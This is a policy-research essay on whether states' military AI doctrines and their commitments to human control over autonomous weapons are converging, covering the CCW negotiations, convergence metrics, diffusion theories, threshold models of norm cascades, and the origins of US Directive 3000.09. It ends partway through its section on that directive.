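# Do national military AI doctrines converge, and what drives human-control commitments?

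## What is being compared: doctrines, human-control phrases and convergence

A state's military AI doctrine is the set of official documents, such as strategies, directives, ethical principles and manuals, that set out how its armed forces may develop and use artificial intelligence. Since the early 2010s, many states have said in some form, either in these documents or in speeches at the United Nations, that a human must keep control, judgement or responsibility over the use of force. Any such official statement is a human-control commitment. Russia, Austria and the United Kingdom all make these commitments, though they disagree about whether the world needs new law on weapons that choose their own targets.

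That raises three questions. Are national doctrines becoming alike, or do they only share some vocabulary? If they are becoming alike, is it because states copy countries they respect, give way to a stronger ally, keep pace with a rival, or learn from what others have tried? And do states that commit to human control buy different weapons from those that do not?

Armies have used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, according to a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026, while binding international standards written for autonomous weapons are close to non-existent. International humanitarian law still applies, including the duties to tell civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm. But a state's own doctrine is the main limit on how much a machine may decide. Spreading human-control commitments is worth a great deal of diplomatic effort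 if they change what armies buy and use, though it may mostly produce reassurance if they don't.

### Autonomous weapons and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on whether the weapon has a crew or how sophisticated its software is. A remotely piloted drone is uncrewed but not autonomous, because a person chooses its targets. Some guns designed in the 1970s are autonomous, though they contain nothing that anyone would now call AI.

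Soldiers and lawyers usually describe the human's place with the image of a loop.

- **In the loop:** the weapon cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper watch the aircraft's video from a ground station, pick a target and release the missile themselves.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles in its automatic mode, and the crew can order it to hold fire.
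- **Out of the loop:** nobody steps in after launch. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles an area and strikes by diving on a target. It searches for the emissions of enemy radars and dives on one when it finds it.

These labels are useful but less informative than they seem. A sailor can switch a Phalanx between modes, so a label describes how the weapon is being used as much as the weapon itself. A person can also be formally in or on the loop without doing much. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots warns that automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output, threatens real human control, which is a problem for anyone who approves targets proposed by a computer. Supervision is also limited by time. In a 2026 United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate to the UN talks gives the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a human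 operator is unlikely to be able to intervene meaningfully.

### The forum where states argue over the words

Most of the international debate takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular arms, such as incendiary and blinding laser weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, when they asked their chair to convene an informal meeting of experts. A formal Group of Governmental Experts has worked on the subject since 2017. Its mandate requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus (CCW Group of Governmental Experts, 2022), so a text passes only if no party objects.

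The consensus rule has large effects. In September 2026 the Group agreed on a set of elements for a possible instrument, but in November the treaty's Review Conference failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to US and Russian opposition. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the parties settled for agreeing to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This can mislead anyone who studies convergence, because a consensus text shows what no government was willing to block on the day, which may be much more or less than what governments put into their own doctrine.

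The Group's own definition now describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by the human operator. The lawyer Aurel Sari, who gives this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), argues that it leaves a lot open. Because the definition depends on what the system can do, and the components need only operate together, a distant sensor that might feed data to a targeting network could arguably count as part of the weapon.

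A single verb can change which weapons count as autonomous. In May 2025 Israel, South Korea and Singapore wanted the definition to include "identify" alongside "select" and "engage". Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, records Austria's objection that only one of the five loitering munitions in the chair's list of examples would then still count as autonomous. The United States favoured the extra verb partly because it would exclude old contact mines, which explode when touched, without identifying a target. So two researchers using different definitions can get very different totals when they count the states that own autonomous weapons. The same problem arises within the United States, where Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons as exposing the lack of any agreed definition.

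### Three phrases for the human role

Campaigners, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many states use the phrase *meaningful human control* to mean that a human must play a substantive part in each use of force, though they differ over what that takes. Human Rights Watch told the May 2025 meeting that a person should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it, because someone has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive as the scene changes. The ICRC's position is looser. It holds that the user must keep control over the weapon's effects but does not need direct physical control of the weapon at every moment.

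The American phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment", from the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise such judgment over the use of force. "Judgment" is weaker than "control", since a commander can exercise judgment before launch and then do nothing more, and "appropriate" sets no minimum. Varella reports that US diplomats defend the wording on legal grounds, arguing that no treaty or customary rule requires human control as such, and that controlling a weapon is one of several ways to comply with the law.

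*Context-appropriate human judgement and control* is a compromise that Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, put into his draft. It has both nouns and lets the amount vary with the situation. Australia, Brazil, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom backed it in May 2025, along with Austria and Belgium, which would have preferred "meaningful". Israel, Russia and the United States opposed it. (The chair described the requirement in the report of September 2026 as one of "control and human judgment", a change with its own history.)

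Several delegations in 2025 distinguished judgement from control, and the distinction is useful. Judgement is the decision to use a particular weapon at a particular time and place against a particular type of target. Control is whatever keeps the weapon's effects within that decision, such as tests before it enters service, limits on area and duration, and a way to switch it off.

The *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), has the most detail on control. Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. They should also ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, and that someone can deactivate it in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.

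### One drone, three answers

Jamming can cut the radio link while an operator is flying a small attack drone towards an armoured vehicle, leaving the drone to finish the attack alone. Two cases need separate treatment. In the *marked-target* case, the operator has already locked the drone onto that vehicle, and the software only steers the last stretch. In the *search* case, the link fails earlier, and the drone looks for any vehicle that matches a stored profile.

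| Phrase | Marked target | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Acceptable if the operator's judgement is seconds old; doubtful if minutes have passed and people may have moved | Unacceptable if a human must choose the actual targets; arguable if control over effects is enough |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Acceptable | Acceptable for a weapon approved as autonomous, with the judgement made at launch |
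| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Acceptable if the drone can disable itself, since nobody can now switch it off | Depends on the place: perhaps over open sea, hardly in a town |

The American answers follow fairly directly from the directive. Its 2012 text expressly barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses communications from attacking targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. This permits the marked-target strike but rules out the search if the drone is classed as semi-autonomous. The directive has a separate category for autonomous weapons, however, with its own approval process.

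The meaning of the compromise phrase depends on the measures attached to it. Germany and Australia both said in 2025 that control need not happen at the same time as the attack, and Germany expected it to come mostly before the weapon selects a target. Ireland's delegate suggested that a place with few civilians, such as the open sea, might call for less direct control than a city.

Supporters of "meaningful" human control disagree about weapons that search for their own targets. Bangladesh argued in August 2026 that human control "should not end with defining a category of targets" and must extend to the specific targets, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) instead proposes banning autonomous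 weapons whose target profile represents people and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Under these proposals, a drone that searches for tanks might be allowed, with other limits in place, but one that searches for soldiers would be banned.

The marked-target drone may also fall outside the definition of an autonomous weapon used in Geneva. According to a United Nations transcript, hours before the Group adopted its report, the chair distinguished between targets that the attackers had themselves determined, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system picks. He said that only a weapon given a class of targets falls squarely within the definition. Ireland had called this exclusion a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther the weapon travels.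 That objection seems right for a drone that flies on for twenty minutes, but much less pressing for one that flies on for five seconds.

### Four levels at which states can be alike

Since states attach different meanings to the same phrase, "doctrines are converging" could refer to at least four things.

The shallowest level is *words*, the terms that a government uses in public. Next come *rules*, the instructions that bind its own forces, such as an order that no drone may attack a person without an operator's approval. *Institutions* are the bodies and procedures that put rules into effect, such as legal reviews of new weapons, testing, and sign-off by a named official. The last level is *practice*, which covers what the armed forces buy, how they set it up, and what they do with it in combat. Social scientists call a persistent gap between what an organisation declares and what it does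 *decoupling*.

A search for the phrase "human control" would count Russia and Austria as alike, although their positions differ widely. At the Review Conference's preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria insisted that humans must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and asked for a treaty on the matter. Russia called human control an important element in ensuring that these weapons comply with the law, but said states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. Both statements are in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

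Institutions can also diverge in ways that are easy to miss. The chair's draft includes legal reviews of new weapons, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires of states that have joined the protocol. Türkiye is not a party, and its delegate put on record in September 2026 that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations. Procurement is also worth examining, because the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in the notice for a briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, described it as the phase at which buyers specify how humans and machines will interact. A commitment left out of the purchase contract will probably not be built into the weapon.

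The limited evidence of growing agreement comes mainly from states' own statements. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research facilitated five regional consultations on military AI in 2025, and in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina found clearer convergence than the year before on core concerns, including compliance with international law and risk reduction. She also found no single pathway to governing the technology, uneven capacity, and a widely felt need to turn principles into working procedures. States did report progress on national strategies and legal review, but governments describing themselves in a meeting provide weaker evidence of their rules and practice than of their public positions. Rules and practice are also harder to check, because rules are only partly public and the settings on a drone in combat are usually secret.

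### Measuring convergence

Policy convergence means growth in the similarity of states' policies over time, whatever the cause. *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, by Holzinger and Knill, treats the indicators of convergence separately from the mechanisms that might produce it. That order is sensible because there is little point in explaining a trend before establishing that it exists. Political scientists have several measures of convergence, named after Greek letters. Suppose each state *i* has a score *x* for its policy.

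- **Sigma-convergence** is a fall in variation. Take the standard deviation of the scores, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, in an early year and a late one. If it shrinks, the states have become more alike.
- **Beta-convergence** is laggards catching up with leaders. Fit a line, *change in score = a + b × starting score*. If *b* is negative, states that started low have moved up more than states that started high.
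- **Delta-convergence** is a fall in distance to a model policy. Choose a model with score *m* and average the gaps |*x* − *m*| across states.

A change in the mean shows which direction policies are moving, which none of the three shows on its own. Knill (2005) listed whether policies converge on the strictest or the laxest standard among the field's open questions.

In this invented example, five states are scored from 0 to 3 on their words and their rules, in 2016 and again in 2026. For words, 0 means silence, 1 a general mention of responsible use, 2 a commitment to human control, and 3 a commitment with stated limits on targets, time and area. Rules are scored on the same scale, but only orders that bind the state's own forces count. The model policy scores 3.

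| State | Words 2016 | Words 2026 | Rules 2016 | Rules 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation (sigma) | 1.17 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Average distance to model (delta) | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Every measure shows strong convergence in words. The standard deviation more than halves, the distance to the model falls by two thirds, and the slope *b* is about −0.6, because D and E started at zero and rose the most. This finding applies only to speeches.

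On rules, the spread grows from 0.75 to 1.10 and the slope is positive (about +0.4) because state A, the leader, moved and the other four states did not. Delta still falls slightly, but only because state A closed its own gap. Reporting delta alone could therefore suggest that the five states had converged when their rules had moved further apart.

Beta can also show dramatic catching up between two states that end exactly as far apart as they began, as when one falls from 3 to 0 while the other climbs from 0 to 3. Averages treat the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. This is convenient but probably wrong, since a government gives up far less by making a first vague mention than by accepting a binding limit on its weapons.

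Delta is especially weak as a measure for this subject because the result depends on which model someone chooses. If the model for rules is set at 2, a binding commitment with no listed limits, the average distance rises from 1.2 to 1.4 on the same data, and the small convergence becomes a small divergence. Real states also disagree about the model. A government that adopts the American phrase has matched the US directive exactly, but it may hardly have moved toward meaningful human control as Human Rights Watch understands it.

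## Why policies spread, and how to tell the causes apart

A falling standard deviation shows that states' policies have become more alike, but not why. Thirty governments may have seen the same drone footage from Ukraine and independently written the same sentence about human control, or one may have written it and the other twenty-nine copied it. Only the second case is policy diffusion, in which one state's choice changes the likelihood that others make the same choice. *Transnational diffusion*, a survey of the field, reports that scholars agree on defining diffusion as a consequence of interdependence between states.

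*Introduction* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006), which opens a journal symposium on how free markets and democracy spread, takes as its null hypothesis that each government chooses its policies independently. To establish diffusion, researchers must show that domestic conditions alone can't predict when a government acts. Few writers on military AI try to meet this demanding standard.

### Four mechanisms and what each predicts

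Simmons and her co-authors distinguish four mechanisms: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They wrote about privatisation and tax, so the application to weapons below extends their argument.

Under coercion, a powerful state changes the incentives weaker states face until they adopt the policy it prefers. For military AI this mostly means alliance pressure, such as a technical standard that a partner's drones must meet before they can join a shared network. Coercion doesn't require threats. When a large financial centre sets a rule for its banks, smaller countries often adopt it because they have to deal with that centre, and Simmons and colleagues discuss this as a soft form of coercion that may be unintended. To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to identify the state applying the pressure, show that it wanted the policy, and find that the states most dependent on it adopted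 soonest. However, weaker governments sometimes welcome the pressure. Some scholars argue that governments take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want outsiders to impose the conditions, and a defence minister losing an argument with his own generals could use an ally's demands in the same way.

Competition spreads policies between equals. In the economic version, governments that prefer strict regulation keep it until one competitor loosens its rules and the rest follow for fear of losing investment. The military equivalent is a government that would prefer an operator to approve every strike, but drops the requirement because its rival's drones no longer wait for approval. A mistaken belief that the rival has made this change can have the same effect, just as capital moves when investors merely believe that a policy helps. The theory also assumes that governments know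 a great deal about what their competitors do, which fits tax rates, which are public, much better than the software settings of a drone.

Learning is a change of belief in response to evidence from elsewhere. Suppose a defence ministry thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that requiring human approval loses too many engagements to be worth keeping. It then receives a report from a foreign war that would be twice as likely if this were true as if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the odds double from 2:3 to 4:3, and the ministry's estimate rises to 57 per cent. A second report of the same strength raises it to 73 per cent. The belief may still be false, because the ministry may hear only about the drones' successes and never about the bystanders they hit. Lee and Strang found similarly lopsided learning in their symposium study of public employment cuts in rich countries. Governments acted on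 evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors did.

In emulation, governments adopt a policy because respected or similar states have it, whether or not it has been shown to work. Professional groups and campaigners often carry the idea across borders, and governments are most receptive to states they see as similar because of language, history or religion. Researchers can therefore test for emulation by checking whether membership in such networks predicts adoption after accounting for the other three mechanisms.

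The mechanisms make different predictions about human-control commitments.

| Mechanism | Who adopts first | Who follows whom | What wording spreads | What happens if the leader changes course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion (alliance pressure) | The strongest state, then the allies that most need its weapons and protection | Weak follow strong | The leader's own terms, especially in shared standards and contracts | Followers drift too, the reluctant ones first, unless they have written the rule into their own law |
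| Competition | A state that sees an advantage, or fears losing one | Rivals of similar strength follow each other | Little; each state makes its restraint conditional on the other side's | Rivals respond in kind, so loosening spreads |
| Learning | States with combat or testing experience | States facing similar conditions follow those with good results | Practical parts that worked, such as test procedures or time limits | Followers keep the rule unless the leader had new evidence |
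| Emulation | Prestigious states, or those with active campaigners | States follow those they see as peers or models | Whole phrases, including parts the follower has no use for | Many keep the phrase, or turn to another model |
| Independent choice (no diffusion) | States whose own circumstances call for the policy | Nobody follows anybody | Each government's own | Nothing |

The last column is the most useful for research. A change of government in Washington changes what the United States wants, but not public opinion, geography or the law in Estonia. If Estonia's policy then changes too, its own circumstances are a poor explanation. Shared wording is good evidence that a text spread, because two governments are unlikely to invent an odd phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" independently. It can't show why the text spread, since a government may copy an ally under pressure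 or copy a policy it admires.

The mechanisms also overlap more than the table suggests, as Simmons and her co-authors admit. A government that learns only from countries it already admires is close to emulating them. *Policy Diffusion*, a later article on the same mechanisms, separates coercion from the other three. Coerced states adopt a policy because someone powerful enforces it, while under the other mechanisms governments react to each other's decisions.

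### Norm cascades and the tipping point

Some policies become standards that respectable states are expected to meet. In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink described this process as a three-stage life cycle.

In the first stage, emergence, campaigners whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of states. Henry Dunant did this for the protection of wounded soldiers after he saw the battle of Solferino in 1859, and the Red Cross grew out of his efforts. Once enough states have accepted the standard, a norm cascade begins, and the norm spreads quickly because holding out has become harder. States now join even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want legitimacy, want to fit in, or want others to think well of them. In the last stage, internalisation, people stop arguing about the norm, as nearly everyone has about whether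 women should vote.

Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before about a third of all states have adopted it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, roughly a third of those that existed in 1930, and then spread to some forty-eight more in the next twenty years. About sixty states, again close to a third, supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and more than 120 had signed the treaty by December.

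By this count, support for a treaty on autonomous weapons passed the tipping point of a third of countries, or 65, some time ago. *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions, cites figures from the monitoring group Automated Decision Research in which 129 of 195 countries favoured legally binding rules, 12 opposed them and 54 were undecided. Yet the Geneva talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

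The theory's answer is that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, which for landmines meant countries that made or used them. Britain and France, which both produced mines, came to support a ban in mid-1997, shortly before the cascade. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia are obvious candidates for critical states, and both opposed the mandate.

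This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test. Anyone can explain a stalled cascade afterwards by declaring the missing states critical, and Finnemore and Sikkink conceded that nobody had yet explained why norms tip or how to predict when they would. Great-power opposition isn't a reliable predictor either. Petrova argues that the norms against landmines and cluster munitions took off despite the opposition of the United States, Russia and China, and partly because of it. Autonomy looks like a harder case, since mines were a fairly small part of great powers' arsenals and software may become a large part.

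It is also somewhat unclear what would be cascading. Clear norms tend to do better, and writing them into international rules helps because everyone can then recognise a violation. Russia and Austria can both use the phrase "human control", so a commitment that vague could cascade easily without the stricter versions spreading.

### Why a cascade can stop after one state

The arithmetic behind tipping points comes from a model of riots in Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. A person with a threshold of 0 starts a riot alone, and a cautious person might wait for ninety others.

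Replace the crowd with ten states deciding whether to make a human-control commitment, with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The rule for each round is:

*adopters next round = number of states whose threshold is no higher than the number of adopters now*

No state has adopted the commitment at the start, so only the state with threshold 0 adopts it in the first round. That one adopter is enough for the state with threshold 1 to follow, and two adopters are enough for the state with threshold 2. One more state adopts each round, so all ten have made the commitment after ten rounds.

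If one state's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the state with threshold 0 still adopts, but every other state is waiting for at least two adopters, so the process stops at one. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. An observer comparing the two groups would probably conclude that the first was committed to human control and the second was hostile to it, even though nine of the ten states have the same thresholds in both. Granovetter used 100 people in his version and also concluded that it is risky to infer what individuals want from what the group does.

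If states' thresholds for adopting a policy are evenly spread, adoption rises steadily with no tipping point. A tipping point requires many states to be waiting for the same number of others to adopt. If three of ten states have thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, and the other seven have a threshold of 3, the number of adopters goes from 1 to 2 to 3 to 10. The jump comes once three of the ten have adopted, close to the third that Finnemore and Sikkink observed, but that point depends entirely on the thresholds of the other seven.

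The model can also include critical states, whose adoption counts for more than one. If the other states in the group that stalled at one adopter had counted the first state as two, the two states with threshold 2 would have joined. That would have raised the count to four, bringing in the states with thresholds 3 and 4, and adoption would have continued until all ten had adopted. So the identity of the first adopter can decide the outcome even when no state has become more or less cautious.

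Real governments would not follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let individuals sometimes act before their threshold is met, or fail to act after it. Under one of their settings, a state with a 20 per cent threshold has about a 12 per cent chance of adopting in any round when only 10 per cent have adopted. Two states in the stalled group are in that position, so the chance that at least one adopts is about 22 per cent each round, and the gap need not last long. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations of 100 individuals, a little randomness removed most of the fragility that Granovetter had found. They also let adopters drop out, which matters for voluntary declarations because each departure lowers the count that other states watch.

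### Theories made for armies

Scholars of war have their own explanation for why states grow alike, which goes back to Kenneth Waltz's theory of international politics and its starting point, the danger that states pose to each other. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, argues that innovation is hard and risky, so states copy what has already worked and watch other countries' wars closely for clues. *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (Resende-Santos 2007) develops this into a full theory of military imitation and shows how Argentina, Brazil and Chile built mass armies on European lines around the start of the twentieth century.

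"Emulation" has a different meaning in this literature from the one in the table above. In Waltz's account, states copy proven successes because they fear defeat, which combines competition and learning. The sociologists' version applies to states that copy without proof of success.

States also often copy the leading powers more slowly and less uniformly than the theory implies. Taliaferro (2006), in *State building for future wars*, attributes this partly to differences in how well governments can extract resources from their own societies.

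Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it demands. He explained the theory in *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010), an interview for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Expensive innovations, such as aircraft carriers, favour rich states, and the practices needed to project power with carriers have spread to very few countries. Innovations that require armies to reorganise can hurt the leading powers, whose habits suit the previous way of fighting. Horowitz's example is blitzkrieg and the Battle of France. In 2010 he also saw uncrewed combat aircraft as a possible problem for an American military built around carriers, fighters and bombers.

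In *Diffusion Requirements of Military AI*, a bachelor's thesis from Munich, Bayer (2023) objects that the theory assumes spending money is enough to produce an innovation. Bayer prefers Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli's account, in which a state must be able to design and build the technology and must also have the organisation and infrastructure to use it. That seems a fair correction for AI, since a ministry can buy a targeting system and still lack the data, networks and trained operators needed to make it work.

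All of these theories explain the spread of weapons better than the spread of restraints. Foreign attachés can see a new drone win a battle, but when a rule stops a drone from attacking, there is no strike to see. The strongest states also don't offer a single model of restraint to copy. A state can make a commitment in a speech without spending money, so capacity matters only when it tries to keep its promise. It then needs lawyers to review weapons, ranges to test them on, and engineers who can check that the software stays inside its permitted area.

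### Commitments that stay on paper

A state that makes the promise without that capacity will end up decoupling its words from its practice. The idea comes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who argued in 1977 that organisations adopt formal structures because others regard them as proper, then keep those structures separate from their daily work. For example, a company can have an ethics office that no manager consults.

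States also sign commitments that they do not carry out. Simmons and her co-authors cite a study by Strang and Chang of International Labour Organization treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but welfare spending rose afterward only in developed countries. Poorer governments signed without the resources to implement them, which may reflect the norm's influence more than bad faith.

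The distinction between unable and unwilling matters for human control. One army might promise operator approval for every strike but lack a reliable data link, while another has the link but turns the approval step off to save time. Both could make the same promise and behave the same way in battle. Better equipment would close the gap between promise and practice only for the first army, so a researcher who records both simply as decoupled loses information a policymaker would want.

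Decoupling also provides evidence about why policies spread. States that emulate others or give in to an ally have reason to satisfy an audience, and a statement is often enough to do that. A state that has learned from experience that a limit prevents accidents has reason to apply it even when no one is watching. If commitments spread widely but practice does not change, learning becomes a less convincing explanation. Purchases can also help show whether formal commitments ever constrain states or are only made by those that would have behaved well anyway.

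### The standard statistical model

With enough countries and years, researchers can try to measure diffusion. The usual approach takes each state that hasn't yet adopted a policy and estimates the probability *p* that it will do so in a given year:

*ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + b × own trait + c × allies + d × rivals + f × region*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 whatever the right-hand side adds up to. "Own trait" is any characteristic of the state itself, such as its wealth or technology. The last three terms are weighted shares of other states that had adopted by the end of the previous year.

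In an invented example, a state has three allies. It gets most of its weapons from one of them, so the researcher gives that ally a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.3 and 0.1. The main supplier and the ally weighted 0.1 have adopted the policy, so the allied share is 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. One of two equally weighted rivals has adopted it, and so have four of ten neighbours. The coefficients are also invented.

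| Term | Value | Coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline for the year | – | – | −4.0 |
| Own trait (1 if it has a drone industry) | 1 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Allies that have adopted | 0.7 | 2.0 | +1.4 |
| Rivals that have adopted | 0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| Regional peers that have adopted | 0.4 | 1.5 | +0.6 |
| Total | | | −0.5 |

A total of −0.5 corresponds to a probability of 38 per cent. If no other state had adopted, the total would be −3 and the probability about 5 per cent. If the main supplier alone had not adopted, the probability would be 15 per cent. Diffusion in this model means that *c*, *d* or *f* differs from zero. A negative *d* would mean that states avoid what their rivals have adopted.

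The equation leaves out learning, which would need another term for how well the policy has worked for earlier adopters. Economists can measure this with growth or investment. Nobody has a comparable public measure of whether a human-control rule works.

With good data, the method can separate some of the mechanisms. In the same symposium, Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign a bilateral investment treaty when their main competitors for trade and investment had done so. Signing also rose in years when such treaties were associated with larger inflows of foreign investment, which suggests learning. Countries that drew on the International Monetary Fund signed more often, which may reflect pressure. The study found no sign of emulation through region, language or colonial history.

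Horowitz did a similar study of terrorist groups, using regression to examine which ones took up suicide attacks. He found that groups with links to a religiously motivated network of earlier adopters were significantly more likely to do so. His interviewer objected that several groups in contact with Hezbollah hadn't taken up the tactic. Horowitz replied, reasonably, that ties make adoption more likely but don't guarantee it, and said that he had tried to control for ideology and geography. However, groups already inclined towards suicide attacks may have sought out the network.

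### Why the model misleads

States that respond separately to the same event can look as if they are copying each other. Social scientists call the difficulty of telling the two apart Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Suppose ten allies pay no attention to one another. Each has a 10 per cent chance of adopting a human-control policy in a normal year, and one does. Then a war fought with many autonomous drones begins, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and four or five of the remaining nine adopt a policy in the second year. Between the two years, the share of allies that had already adopted a policy rises from 0 to 10 per cent and the adoption rate rises from 10 to 50 per cent, so a model relating the two wrongly estimates that the allies influenced one another.

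Giving every year its own baseline fully removes the effect of a shock only if the shock affects all states equally, and most don't. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine alarmed Poland far more than Peru. Because Poland's allies are mostly in the same neighbourhood, much of that effect would still appear in the "allies" and "region" terms.

The other difficulty is that states choose their allies. Suppose ten states have parliaments that watch their armed forces closely, and this trait both led them to form an alliance and gives each a 50 per cent chance of adopting in any year. Ten states outside the alliance lack the trait and have a 10 per cent chance. After one year, about five allies and one outsider have adopted. In the second year, the remaining allies, about half of whose partners have adopted, still adopt at a rate of 50 per cent, while the remaining outsiders, about a tenth of whose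 peers have adopted, still adopt at 10 per cent. This looks exactly like influence, although no state has influenced another. Measuring parliamentary scrutiny would solve the problem here, but a researcher has to know which trait to measure. The statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas showed in 2011 that observational data on social networks can't in general separate influence from similarity unless the researcher has measured the traits that drive both the ties and the behaviour.

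Simmons and her co-authors give a real example from Latin America, where many people credit American-trained economists with the conversion to free markets. Governments there may have sent students to the University of Chicago because they already favoured free markets, in which case the training resulted from the policy preference and did little to cause it. The same doubt applies to the influence of training officers at an ally's staff college.

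The model can also miss diffusion. When allies negotiate a text for months and endorse it on the same day, the previous year's share of adopters is zero for all of them. They may have pressured and persuaded one another intensely, but they did so before the adoption dates used in the model.

### What researchers have estimated for autonomous weapons

Published studies that fit the full model to military AI doctrine, or to positions on autonomous weapons, are hard to find. In 2023, Bayer found that studies of military AI innovation were descriptive and covered individual countries without comparing them.

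The closest thing to an estimate is Soni (2022), *Predictors of countries' positions on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a student report from IIIT-Delhi, an Indian technical university. It tested six possible predictors of where countries stand on a ban on these weapons. Military requirements and technical capability correlated significantly with a country's position. Domestic development of such weapons, ethics and human rights, public opinion, and the prospect of exports did not. Soni then used the significant variables in a linear regression to predict the positions of countries that had not announced one. All six predictors describe the country itself, so the report in effect estimates only the role of independent choice and leaves out the influence of allies, rivals and neighbours.

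In his University of Pennsylvania bachelor's thesis, *Welcoming the "Killer Robot"*, Harrison Montoya (2024) compared the United States, Brazil, China, Russia and Egypt on three factors: humanitarian beliefs, democracy, and the ability to develop the weapons soon. He found all three explanations equally well supported. That is not very surprising, since three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways and five countries can cover at most five of them.

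Qualitative work suggests that the missing terms matter. The Arms Control Association's *The Global South and Autonomous Weapons Controls* finds that a country's geopolitical situation shapes its approach more than membership of the Global South does. In the model, broad group identity would then have a small coefficient, and threats and partnerships larger ones. Soni's result points the same way but is ambiguous. A country's military requirements depend heavily on what its neighbours have bought, so a variable that seems to measure a state's own trait may also reflect its rivals' choices.

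## The United States: the directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It is usually counted as the first public policy of any state on weapons that choose their own targets. The United States therefore had no foreign model to copy, and if other governments have copied anyone since, it was most likely the United States. The directive's contents therefore matter, and many people who cite it get them wrong.

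Paul Scharre, now at CNAS, led the working group that drafted the directive. The directive's stated purpose was fairly narrow. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the guidelines were meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks on things commanders never meant to attack. American Patriot missile batteries had done this during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, shooting down a British and an American aircraft and killing three airmen.

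### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon itself selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, and three of the department's most senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before it enters service.

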